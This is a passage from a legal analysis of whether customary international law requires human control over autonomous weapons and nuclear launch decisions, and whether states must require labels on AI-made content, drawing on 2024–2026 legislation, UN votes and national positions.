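For several years Congress has passed reporting requirements related to the directive, but the directive's central standard, the duty to preserve human judgement, remains policy rather than law. As Basumallik and colleagues explain, the defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief Congress within 30 days of changing the directive. The 2025 act requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. The 2026 act also requires a written, unclassified notice explaining any waiver within 30 days. These statutes make US practice more visible to other states.

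That policy can be revised quickly. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to remove unnecessary barriers to the rapid deployment of AI and to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had issued an AI strategy memorandum that included the line "speed wins".

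### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

Less than a week after Trump's order, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the directive's standard into statute. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would require the Pentagon to ensure that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Systems would have to allow people to supervise them, intervene and stop them, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. The Pentagon would also have to keep records of how the systems selected targets and track failures and near misses. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

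Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the text as essentially a ban on applying lethal force with AI or autonomous technology "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". "Ban" is a strong word here because the Pentagon interprets the standard's main term. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) has one section on policy and guidance for autonomous weapons and another on human oversight of the use of force.

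Most of the language came from a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and substantial parts came from another by Mark Kelly. Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), would require the Pentagon to provide for supervision and intervention only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". Before fielding a weapon that could select and engage targets without human supervision, the Pentagon would need a certificate from its director of testing. The bill therefore accepts that such weapons may exist, and it would not support a strict supervision rule even if enacted in full.

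The committee approved the defence bill by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it because of its cost and the administration's conduct of the war with Iran. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that the full Senate failed to take up the bill on 14 July, when it voted 50 to 46 on a motion that needed 60 votes. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* reports that the House of Representatives' own version separately required updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons.

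*HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) reports that the House Armed Services Committee released the final text on 8 December. That text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), was still a bill at its release. It has a section on "operational autonomy requirements" for unmanned surface vessels, so Congress is still asking for more autonomy in some weapons programmes. The Senate committee's provisions count as American legislation only if the enacted act includes them, and negotiators often soften or drop provisions written by one chamber's committee.

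Codifying the directive would strengthen the evidence of state practice mainly by making American practice steadier. A president can order the Pentagon to rewrite a directive in 90 days but needs Congress to change a statute, and conclusion 7 gives less weight to the practice of a state that keeps reversing itself. A statute does not outrank a directive as state practice, and the United States would still count as one state.

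Congress's reasons would matter more to opinio juris than the form of the instrument. The Senate committee's text lists compliance with international law as a separate requirement from supervision and fail-safe mechanisms, which suggests that the senators saw supervision as a useful addition to the law of war and not as part of it. Kelly's bill comes a little closer to a legal claim because it defines "ultimate human responsibility" partly as the ability to ensure compliance with international law. A committee report stating that IHL requires human judgement would be better evidence of opinio juris than either text.

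### European positions

The EU's AI Act excludes military systems, so the nearest thing to EU legislation on autonomous weapons is a spending rule. The European Defence Fund pays for joint defence research and development, but the 2021 regulation that created it bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons that leave no possibility of meaningful human control over decisions to select and engage people. It still allows funding for early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures. The Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026) treats the restriction as binding, which it is for applicants. But a member state could develop the same weapon from its own budget, and a funder may refuse to pay for lawful projects. The restriction is therefore good evidence of what EU governments want but weaker evidence of what they think the law requires.

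In December 2023 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons. The replies are useful for identifying custom because each government chose its own words. The EU emphasised that IHL applies in full to these weapons and that humans must make decisions to use lethal force, retain control and remain accountable. France called for a ban on "fully autonomous lethal weapons systems", meaning those that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. For "partially autonomous" systems, it accepted that suitable policies and measures across a weapon's life could provide enough human control.

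Britain replied that it has no fully autonomous weapon systems and does not intend to develop any. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" that provides enough meaningful human control to satisfy British policy, ethical principles and IHL. Because the requirement rests on all three, it is hard to tell how much of it Britain considers a legal obligation. The Lieber Institute places Britain closer to the United States than to France or Germany, and notes that the Netherlands and several Nordic, Baltic and eastern European countries also prefer flexible wording.

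Germany takes the firmest legal position of the three, holding that meaningful human control follows directly from the fundamental principles of IHL. The German armed forces' guidelines and the country's export policy reject lethal systems that operate outside such control. If many governments said the same and acted on it, the supervision rule would have a serious claim to be customary law. But Germany also says that the necessary level of control depends on the weapon and the circumstances, which leaves open when an operator must be able to stop an attack.

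### China, Russia and the evidence behind each position

China's position sounds strict until one reads its definition. In a 2022 working paper, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) recounts, China proposed to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate the others. An unacceptable weapon must have all of the following traits:

- It is lethal.
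- It operates with full autonomy, so that nobody can intervene.
- Nobody can terminate its operation.
- Its effects are indiscriminate.
- It evolves in ways that nobody controls.

A weapon that lacked even one trait would escape the ban. An armed drone that chose its own human targets but had a working off switch would be legal, subject to "appropriate" human involvement. The ban would also add little to existing law, because it would cover only weapons with indiscriminate effects, which IHL already forbids. China says it supports a binding treaty "when conditions are ripe", meaning after states agree on definitions and scope.

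Chinese delegates also tell the GGE that autonomous weapons must always remain under human control to comply with IHL. This is a statement about existing law and deserves some weight as opinio juris. But China says little publicly about how it reviews new weapons, so other states cannot check whether its armed forces act on the statement.

Russia contends that IHL already covers autonomous weapons. In papers to the GGE, it has accepted human control as an important limit but insisted that each state should choose the forms that control takes, thereby rejecting any common measure of it. According to Jurist's report on the November conference, Russia raised procedural objections and cited its own 2024 paper, in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

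| State or body | Position | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Policy directive; statutes require reports, briefings and waiver notices |
| EU | No EU defence money for lethal weapons that exclude meaningful human control over strikes on people | Legislation, but only on funding |
| Germany | Meaningful human control as a requirement of IHL | Military guidelines, export policy and official statements |
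| France | Ban fully autonomous lethal weapons and regulate partially autonomous ones | Mainly official statements; its 2019 defence AI strategy says little about governance |
| United Kingdom | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Defence policy and official statements |
| China | Ban only weapons with all five traits | Official statements; any internal military rules are not public |
| Russia | Human control, in forms that each state chooses | Mainly official statements |

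A legal claim in a diplomatic paper can be better evidence of opinio juris than a statute, but nearly all such claims in the record concern the same negotiations, where governments argue for the treaty they want. Very little of the record consists of binding national rules for armed forces during an attack.

### What the votes and the Geneva mandate add

On 6 November 2025, 156 states in the First Committee supported a resolution urging the CCW parties to finish the elements of an instrument before their 2026 conference. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained. The resolution of 29 October 2026 went further and called for negotiations. It passed by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. According to Løvold, the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it.

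A government could support negotiations whatever its view of existing law, so the vote doesn't show that 163 governments accept the supervision rule, or any of the other three rules, as already binding.

Fewer states qualify as supporters when the criteria are stricter. Even the count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* covers just over half of the UN's members, and it includes some that are only open to negotiating, though the headline presents them all as firm supporters. In September 2025, only 39 states, including France and Germany, declared the GGE's rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations and said they were ready to proceed. These figures come from different dates and sources, so the gaps between them are only a rough guide.

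Public opinion does not count as state practice. Løvold mentions a survey by the polling firm Dynata and the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, in which 94 per cent of British respondents supported a treaty on AI weapons. But Britain did not join the 39 states, and only its government's position matters for custom.

Before the November conference, the Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, ending with a draft protocol. Seven states had wanted 25 days and a draft within a single year. The parties adopted a mandate that kept the two years but dropped the commitment to a protocol. The Swiss government called this a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots criticised the mandate as diluted.

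The mandate leaves the legal form open, so it does not show whether a customary rule exists. It is useful as evidence mostly because of what delegations will say while they work on the text. A government that insists on "must" on the ground that IHL already contains the duty provides evidence of opinio juris, while accepting "must" only as part of a future protocol is much weaker evidence.

### What armed forces do

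The practice that most weakens the approval rule is the long-standing, open use of defensive weapons that can fire without a human approving each shot. Warships carry guns that can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles on their own, because a crew may have only seconds to react. Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, American specialists in military technology, estimated in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015) that at least 30 countries had such defensive systems. Hardly any government has called them unlawful, and Kelly's bill expressly protects systems that intercept incoming threats if human supervision is part of the design. These systems do fit the supervision rule, since an operator can usually switch them off.

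There is much less evidence about offensive weapons that choose human targets. A United Nations panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but did not make clear whether any drone had chosen its own target. Armies have reasons to hide such uses, and fighting in Ukraine has given both sides a strong incentive to make drones that still work when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Unacknowledged uses cannot establish that international law permits such weapons, though they make it harder to argue that states consistently refrain from using them.

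Most reports of AI targeting in Gaza and Iran concern software that proposes targets while humans decide whether to strike them, so the systems are not autonomous weapons. They matter here because they test how much control human approval provides.

The Lieber Institute's account of American policy describes an Israeli system called Lavender, which generated tens of thousands of potential human targets in the first phase of the Gaza war. Operators spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, and the reported error rate was 10 per cent. These figures come from a 2024 investigation by the Israeli magazine +972, which relied on six intelligence officers. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined targets independently.

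If the reports are accurate, the operators formally complied with the approval rule, because a human authorised every strike. But twenty seconds is hardly enough to verify a target or weigh the civilian harm, so the strikes may well have broken the IHL duty to take precautions. A rule that demands only an approving human could therefore permit conduct that existing law forbids. Israel answered the accusation by insisting that its analysts checked the targets, which is evidence of support for the judgement rule because it appeals to that rule.

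O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that American forces used Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic, on the first day of the war with Iran, and that some people suspected it had played a part in a missile attack on a school that killed 175 people, most of them young girls. They cite the technology scholar Kevin Baker, who puts much more of the blame on Maven, targeting software from the company Palantir, and on the officials behind it. According to Baker, old information led Maven to target the school, which had stopped being part of a military compound by 2016. If Baker is right, anyone who approved the strike based on Maven's data would have relied on the same outdated information. The case illustrates the risk of fast targeting, but it does not show what the United States thinks the law requires.

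### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

Early in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over how the armed forces could use Claude. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon refused the extra restrictions and demanded access for "any lawful use". It then reached an agreement with OpenAI that, according to the Lieber Institute, referred to existing policy requirements for human control.

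Anthropic's restrictions were private conduct and do not count towards custom. The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" was official conduct, but it is ambiguous. On its face it respects the law, because a use that broke a customary rule would not be lawful. It also suggests that the Pentagon thinks some fully autonomous weapons are lawful, since it would have had little reason to reject a contract term that merely repeated a legal ban. An equally plausible explanation is that the Pentagon did not want a supplier to set any limits on military operations. The dispute is consistent with Directive 3000.09 and adds only slight evidence against a broad rule.

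### Does IHL already require human control?

The best argument that a rule exists is that IHL addresses people. The first Additional Protocol of 1977 places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Software cannot plan or decide in the legal sense, because it has no legal obligations and no court can hold it responsible. A human must therefore judge whether the target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is acceptable. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* similarly states that the rules on attacks impose obligations on persons, not on weapons.

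In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons affirmed eleven guiding principles, under which international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use them. The parties work by consensus, so the United States, Russia, China and Israel all accepted them. The principles are soft law, but on these two points they restate existing duties.

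A commander who launches a weapon and cannot recall it no longer controls it, but may still be held responsible in court for what it hits. Germany argues that the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution can be met only if a human keeps meaningful control, while the United States argues that judgement before launch can be enough. Both governments accept these duties, but they disagree about what the duties legally require and about how well a person can foresee what an autonomous weapon will do after launch.

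Those who deny that a rule already exists point to the campaign for a treaty, arguing that 163 states would not ask for negotiations if the law were already clear. The ICJ drew a similar inference in 1996 from the General Assembly's repeated requests for a convention banning nuclear weapons. Most governments at the November conference also held that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting, which comes close to admitting a gap in the law.

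This argument is stronger against some wordings than others. France, Germany and the EU favour a treaty with two tiers. The first would prohibit weapons that forces cannot use in compliance with IHL. These are already unlawful, so asking for a written prohibition does not imply that the law lacks one. The second would regulate all other autonomous weapons, for instance by requiring human control throughout their life. States that ask for such regulations are mostly asking for new law. The request for a treaty is therefore good evidence against the supervision rule as existing custom, but not against the judgement rule.

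### Bode and Huelss on weapons already in use

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, scholars of international relations, argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022) that armed forces set standards of appropriate conduct outside formal negotiations by designing, testing and using weapons, often without public debate. Their main evidence is air defence. Over several decades, armies have automated more of the process of finding and engaging targets, so operators now supervise machines they may not fully understand. Bode and Huelss conclude that this practice has made a reduced human role seem normal, while diplomats discuss autonomous weapons as if they were still to come.

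During the Iraq war in 2003, the American Patriot system misidentified a British and an American aircraft as threats, and Patriot batteries shot them down, killing the crews. Humans were present each time, but they had little time or information to correct the mistake.

The norms Bode and Huelss describe are not automatically customary law. They reflect what practitioners regard as appropriate, which may be a matter of habit or military convenience, while custom also requires states to accept the practice as law. Air defence is also a special case, because its targets are usually missiles and aircraft, often far from civilians. In 2012 the ICJ refused to treat laws that grew out of traffic accidents as evidence about wartime massacres, and a lawyer should be similarly cautious about drawing conclusions from a ship's defensive gun about a drone that targets people in a town.

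The argument is stronger as a warning about what the judgement rule could come to require. Even if the rule is binding custom, its meaning will depend on how armies apply it. If they routinely treat a few seconds of attention as adequate judgement and no one protests, the rule may end up requiring no more than that. States that want a demanding rule need to object to particular uses as well as vote for resolutions.

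### Persistent objectors or a missing general practice

Only five states voted against negotiations in October 2026, and they might be classed as persistent objectors, who cannot block a rule for other states. The United States has the strongest record for that status, because it has clearly and repeatedly told the GGE that IHL does not require a fixed standard of human control. But it has never objected to the judgement rule, which it cites in its own defence.

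Votes alone are weaker evidence of a legal objection, because a vote against negotiations may express dislike of a treaty, the forum or the timetable. The United States voted for the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and against the First Committee's texts of 2025 and 2026, but it objected to fixed control standards throughout. Israel, Belarus and North Korea would each need to reject the rule in a clear statement to establish a legal objection. Russia accepts human control in some form, so its legal objection is narrower than its votes suggest.

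Persistent objection matters only once a rule has formed, however, and the supervision rule has not. The United States, Russia and Israel are specially affected states on any reasonable view, as is China, which wants a treaty only under conditions that it can say have not yet been met. Others, such as Ukraine, are both users and targets. Because so many of the main users are opposed or uncommitted, there is not enough state practice for a general rule to form. Calling these states persistent objectors would assume that the other states had already made the rule.

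A rule could eventually form despite the main users' refusal if armed forces in many regions adopted a common standard, explained it as a legal duty and protested when others broke it. The main users might then be a few objectors exempt from the rule. At present, even supporters of a treaty have few public military directives to cite as practice.

### Verdict on each wording

| Candidate rule | Conduct | Acceptance as law | Result |
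|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rule | At least 30 countries have had defensive systems that do not need approval for each shot | Almost none | Absent |
| Supervision rule | Some directives and guidelines, with different standards | Germany supports a version; the United States denies any fixed standard | Not established, possibly at an early stage |
| Ban on uncontrollable weapons | No state openly claims to use them | Several states call them unacceptable, mostly while proposing a treaty | Not established as a separate rule |
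| Judgement rule | Military manuals, legal reviews and official defences of particular strikes | Broad, including the United States | Established as part of existing IHL |

Governments that otherwise disagree condemn uncontrollable weapons, but this is weak evidence of a legal ban because they condemn different weapons. France would ban weapons outside human control and a responsible chain of command, while China would ban only those with all five traits. The two positions support a common rule only where they overlap, and every weapon in that overlap has indiscriminate effects and is therefore already illegal. The absence of such weapons from battlefields is also weak evidence. A commander has little use for a weapon that nobody can stop and that changes its own behaviour, so armies would avoid it even without a legal rule.

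Most campaigners have the supervision rule in mind, but it does not yet satisfy either element of customary international law. State practice is neither uniform nor representative, and the largest military power expressly denies that the law requires such supervision. The votes at the United Nations may be the start of a legal conviction, like the "nascent opinio juris" that the ICJ found on nuclear weapons, but that case also shows that a rule can remain at that stage for a long time while major powers depend on the weapon.

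The judgement rule passes because it applies duties that already bind every state, so it needs no new custom specific to AI. The *Nuclear Weapons* opinion supports this approach, since the court applied the general rules of IHL to nuclear weapons even though it found no specific ban on them. A commander would break the rule by sending an autonomous drone to hunt for hours over a city without knowing how it told fighters from civilians or who would be there, even if the drone had an off switch. Sending the same drone against a column of tanks in an empty desert probably would not break the rule.

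## Two contrasting cases: nuclear launch decisions and labels on AI-made content

As far as outsiders can tell, no government has ever let a machine decide to fire a nuclear weapon. But only nine states have nuclear weapons, and they keep their launch systems secret. Labels on AI-made images, audio and text are much easier to study because more than 30 states now require them in published rules. However, those rules differ, and governments wrote them to deal with fraud and deception at home. Both candidate rules fail the checklist, but at different steps.

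### How far the nuclear rule reaches

The candidate rule is that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. A state complies by not handing that decision to software. The ILC warned in its commentary that cases about prohibitions tend to depend on whether states accept their own inaction as law, because there is little positive conduct to examine.

Government statements on human control over nuclear weapons vary widely in scope. Meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France had already gone further in a 2022 working paper for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, promising human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded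 human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, meaning the sensors, networks and procedures through which leaders receive warnings and send orders.

Suppose software detects incoming missiles, ranks the possible responses and gives a president four minutes to choose one. The president makes the decision, so the system satisfies the Lima wording. The 2022 commitment might still rule it out, because the software controls nearly everything that informs the decision. In 1983 Soviet satellites reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. A rule that covers only the final decision would not require a person to check such warnings.

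The candidate rule is also unclear about orders given in advance. A leader could order missiles to be launched if sensors detect an attack and headquarters stops communicating. A human would have made the decision, but perhaps years before the launch and without knowing the circumstances.

### What the nine nuclear-armed states have committed to

Congress put a version of the rule into the US defence act for fiscal 2025. Section 1638 makes it American policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that "positive human actions" are necessary to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section is a statement of policy with no penalty. In 2023, members of both parties had proposed banning federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass the ban.

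North Korea also addresses the point in its 2022 law on nuclear forces, which gives the country's leader sole command but provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system. This may mean only that officers must carry out a plan approved beforehand. Even so, the law cannot count as support for the candidate rule.

Russia inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for passing on launch orders if an attack killed the leadership. Former Soviet officers have described a small bunker crew that had to take the last step, so even Perimeter probably kept a human in the process.

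| State | Nearest public position | First Committee vote, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Statute of 2024, joint commitment of 2022, statement with China | Against |
| Britain | Joint commitment of 2022; its defence AI strategy also promises human political control | Against |
| France | Joint commitment of 2022 | Against |
| China | Statement with the United States, 2024 | Did not vote against |
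| Russia | Nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to the president | Against |
| India | Doctrine of 2003 reserves retaliation to the civilian leadership | Did not vote against |
| Pakistan | Endorsed the 2024 REAIM blueprint, which repeats the 2022 commitment | Did not vote against |
| Israel | Does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons | Against |
| North Korea | Law of 2022 provides for an "automatic" strike in some conditions | Against |

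Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have therefore endorsed human control specifically in connection with AI. The Indian and Russian doctrines say who may authorise a launch, which is consistent with the candidate rule. But they were written to settle which people hold that power, possibly without any thought of whether a machine could.

American diplomacy also suggests that Washington sees the commitment as a policy that states should adopt. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, invited China and Russia to match the 2022 commitment and called it a "norm of responsible behavior", a phrase diplomats generally use for soft law. The first version of the American declaration on military AI, in February 2023, also contained the nuclear commitment, but the State Department dropped it from the version that other governments joined that November.

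### The General Assembly votes

Mexico proposed the resolution on AI in nuclear command, and the First Committee adopted it in 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*, a bulletin by disarmament campaigners, lists the eight opponents as Argentina, Burundi, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. Six of them have nuclear weapons. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) gives the count as 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

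At the same meeting, the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Britain and France neither opposed it nor abstained, so their objection was to something in the nuclear resolution.

Human control over launches is unlikely to be the reason for the no votes, because the Assembly had cited the two countries' own policy in the preamble. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) contains more likely reasons. It covers whole command systems, urges nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines on the subject and calls the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. A government committed to deterrence could object to all of this and still insist that only its head of government may order a launch. The no votes are therefore weak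 evidence of opposition to the candidate rule on human control.

The United States voted against both resolutions. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, it warned that the broader one could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control". This objection concerns the UN's involvement in governing AI. To become a persistent objector to a rule on nuclear launches, the United States would have to say that international law allows a machine to make the launch decision, which would be at odds with its own statute.

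The yes votes do not prove much either. The Assembly did not claim in the resolution that existing law already requires human control, despite the strong verb "demands", and it did not mention humanitarian law. It urged nuclear-armed states "that have not yet done so" to adopt policies on the subject and called for common understandings and confidence-building measures. Governments that thought a binding rule already existed would more naturally have called on those states to obey it.

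*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, describes the resolution as a cautious step limited by great-power rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The Assembly also put the subject on the agenda of its 2026 session, giving the nine another chance to state their views.

### Is the restraint a practice that states accept as law?

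The United States, Britain, France and China have shown deliberate restraint, because each government considered AI and announced that humans would stay in control of nuclear launch decisions. Israel has said nothing on the subject, and its silence is not evidence of deliberate restraint.

Other states must also be able to observe the restraint, and the evidence on this point is much poorer. Everyone can see that nuclear weapons remain unused, so nobody has seen how a modern launch decision would work, and outsiders cannot inspect the software that would feed into it. They have to rely on what governments publish. The ILC gave more weight to considered statements by senior officials than to casual remarks by junior ones, so an undertaking by two presidents is good evidence of policy, but it does not let anyone check the systems.

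The evidence for the candidate rule is weakest on opinio juris. The United States, Britain and France tied their 2022 commitment to "long-standing policy", and Congress also used the word "policy". At Lima, the two presidents affirmed a "need", which could be legal, moral or practical. States also have an obvious non-legal reason for restraint, since a leader who hands the launch decision to a machine gives up control over the state's most dangerous weapons. The ILC noted that conduct is more likely to reflect acceptance as law when it goes against a state's clear interests or places a significant burden on it. Human control does carry a risk, since a surprise attack might kill the leaders before they could respond, but most governments evidently think that risk worth taking on strategic grounds.

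States without nuclear weapons can contribute by reacting to what the nine nuclear-armed states do. On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control (Associated Press, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, 95.5 WSB, 2026). Another 46 countries attended the conference as observers, but all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it. Latin American governments have been especially active. *Latin America's Long Game* (Anduiza, 2026) connects their campaign on AI to the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made the region a nuclear-weapon-free zone.

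The positions of these governments are weak evidence for the candidate rule, however. The parties to the prohibition treaty have renounced nuclear weapons, and many of them hold that any use would be illegal, so they are unlikely to think that a human order is enough to make a launch lawful. This probably explains why the Assembly attached the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" to its demand. Non-nuclear states want human control as a temporary safeguard, and many of them believe that the law bans nuclear weapons completely.

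The practice of nine states may be enough to establish a norm on nuclear launch decisions, since no others have occasion to act. With so few states, however, each one's position matters a great deal. North Korea's contrary statute is a more serious inconsistency among nine states than it would be among 190, and Israel, India and Russia have left their views on AI unclear.

The more promising argument starts from general humanitarian law, as the argument about autonomous weapons did. If software alone chose to launch, nobody would have made the judgements about targets and civilian harm that this law requires. An automatic strike ordered years in advance would be almost as hard to defend, because whoever gave the order could not know who would be in the target area.

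Britain and France would contest part of this. When they joined the first Additional Protocol of 1977, both declared that its new rules apply only to conventional weapons. But they remain bound by the older customary duties, including distinction. The narrower rule "No state may launch a nuclear attack unless a person has judged whether it complies with IHL" is therefore an application of existing law. The original candidate rule is not established. It would cover every use of nuclear weapons and require a human decision as such, which none of the nine nuclear-armed states has clearly accepted as a legal duty.

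### Who has to label AI-made content

The candidate norm "AI-made images, audio and text must be labelled" omits who must do the labelling. As a duty on states, it becomes "Every state must require companies to label AI-made images, audio and text."

China acted early. Deng, in *Shape of China's AI regulations and prospects*, describes rules from 2023 that require clear labels on synthetic content that might confuse the public and forbid anyone to delete, alter or hide them. More detailed measures took effect in September 2025. Services must now put a visible or audible label on content that could mislead people, and hide a second label in the file's metadata, the information stored with the content. Social media platforms must check for the hidden label and warn viewers when they find one or suspect that a post is AI-made. Users must also declare AI-made posts.

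The EU AI Act divides labelling duties differently. Companies that supply generative AI must make its output detectable by machine as AI-made. Professional users, including public bodies, must tell people when they publish a deepfake, meaning realistic AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video. They must also disclose when text they publish on matters of public interest is AI-written, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

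India took longer to settle on a rule. According to the lawyer Aprajita Rana, writing in the same regional guide as Deng, a 2024 government advisory called for labels and for official approval before companies deployed AI models. The government replaced it with a revised advisory after industry objected. Binding rules on labels followed in February 2026. A draft would have required the label to cover at least a tenth of an image, but the final rules require only that it be prominent.

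| Jurisdiction | Applies from | Whom it binds | What they must mark | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | September 2025 | AI services, platforms, app stores and users who post | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | Penalties under existing internet and data laws |
| South Korea | January 2026 | AI businesses, including foreign ones that affect Korean users | Generative AI output, with a clearer notice for realistic fakes | Fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period of at least a year |
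| India | February 2026 | Online platforms and services that create or share content | Realistic images, audio and video; text is outside the rules | Loss of legal protection for content that users post |
| Vietnam | March 2026 | Suppliers and professional users of AI | Audio, images and video; also text that could mislead people about real events or persons | Administrative fines that the government sets separately |
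| EU | August 2026, with a short extension for systems already on sale | Suppliers and professional users of AI | Machine-readable marks on all synthetic content; visible notices for deepfakes and some text | Up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |
| California | August 2026 | Suppliers of AI systems with more than a million monthly users | Images, audio and video | $5,000 per violation per day |

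Kazakhstan's AI law also requires labels. With the 27 EU members, China, South Korea, India and Vietnam, that makes at least 32 states. They include one-party states and liberal democracies in Asia and Europe, and they adopted these rules within about three years, which is unusually fast for such a varied group.

### How much the labelling laws agree

Counting the laws overstates how much they agree. The candidate rule requires labels on text everywhere, but India leaves out text, which is enough to defeat the rule as worded. The EU requires a visible notice only for certain text. California also leaves out text, partly because a mark is much easier to keep in an image file than in a paragraph that somebody can retype.

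"Label" can also mean a caption that viewers can see or metadata that only software can read. China generally requires both for content that could mislead. The EU requires suppliers to add machine-readable labels and makes professional users responsible for visible ones. The labelling laws therefore have the same weakness as the ten-mile limit on bays in the 1951 fisheries case, which the International Court of Justice did not accept as a general rule because states' practice differed.

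Reduced to its common core, the candidate would read something like "Every state must require companies that offer AI tools for making realistic images, audio or video to mark the output in some way." All 32 states could support that, but a company could comply with a hidden tag that no ordinary viewer ever sees, which falls short of what most people understand by a labelling rule.

Some important states have not adopted even the common core. The United States, which has more of the leading AI companies than any other country, has no federal law requiring general labels on AI-made content. California's statute counts for little against the position of the federal executive, whose December 2025 order against state AI laws covers those that compel companies to disclose information in ways that might violate the constitutional right to free speech. Japan and Britain have no general labelling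 duty either. These states have had the opportunity to act, and their choice not to is contrary practice.

### Why governments require labels

The official reasons for these laws are domestic. The preamble to the EU AI Act refers to misinformation, manipulation at scale, fraud, impersonation and the deception of consumers, and links the duties to trust in the "information ecosystem". The Chinese measures refer to the healthy development of AI, the rights of citizens and the public interest, and cite earlier Chinese laws as their basis. South Korea's act is meant to protect people's rights and dignity and to strengthen the country's competitiveness. India issued its rules under powers in its Information Technology Act of 2000.

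Ministers spoke in similar terms. When India published its draft in October 2025, the information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that members of parliament and others had demanded action because deepfakes were harming society. South Korean officials described labels as a minimum safeguard against the misuse of AI. None of these governments presented its law as required by international law.

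Convenience also explains some of the similarity. California's legislature postponed its law from January 2026 to 2 August 2026, the day the EU's duties began to apply. A common date helps companies that sell in both markets, but the shared date does not show whether Californian legislators felt legally obliged.

Labelling laws also cost governments little, because companies pay for the technology and do most of the work. They can bring benefits at home, such as fewer scams or, in China's case, closer official oversight of what people post. The ILC's point about costly conduct therefore does not help an advocate here. A state that made its own military or intelligence services label their AI-made material would be stronger evidence, because it would be giving up a means of deception.

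International texts come closer to stating a duty. In 2024 the General Assembly encouraged watermarking and labelling, but only where technically feasible and appropriate. The Global Digital Compact, which governments adopted later that year, called on technology companies to use such methods and so created no duty for states. Parties to the Council of Europe's AI convention must have adequate transparency requirements, including for identifying AI-made content. But a government that required labels because it had ratified the convention would only be applying a treaty, and in 1969 the ICJ discounted boundaries drawn by treaty parties for that reason. Statements of the same duty by states outside the convention, such as China or India, would be stronger evidence of custom, but those states have made none.

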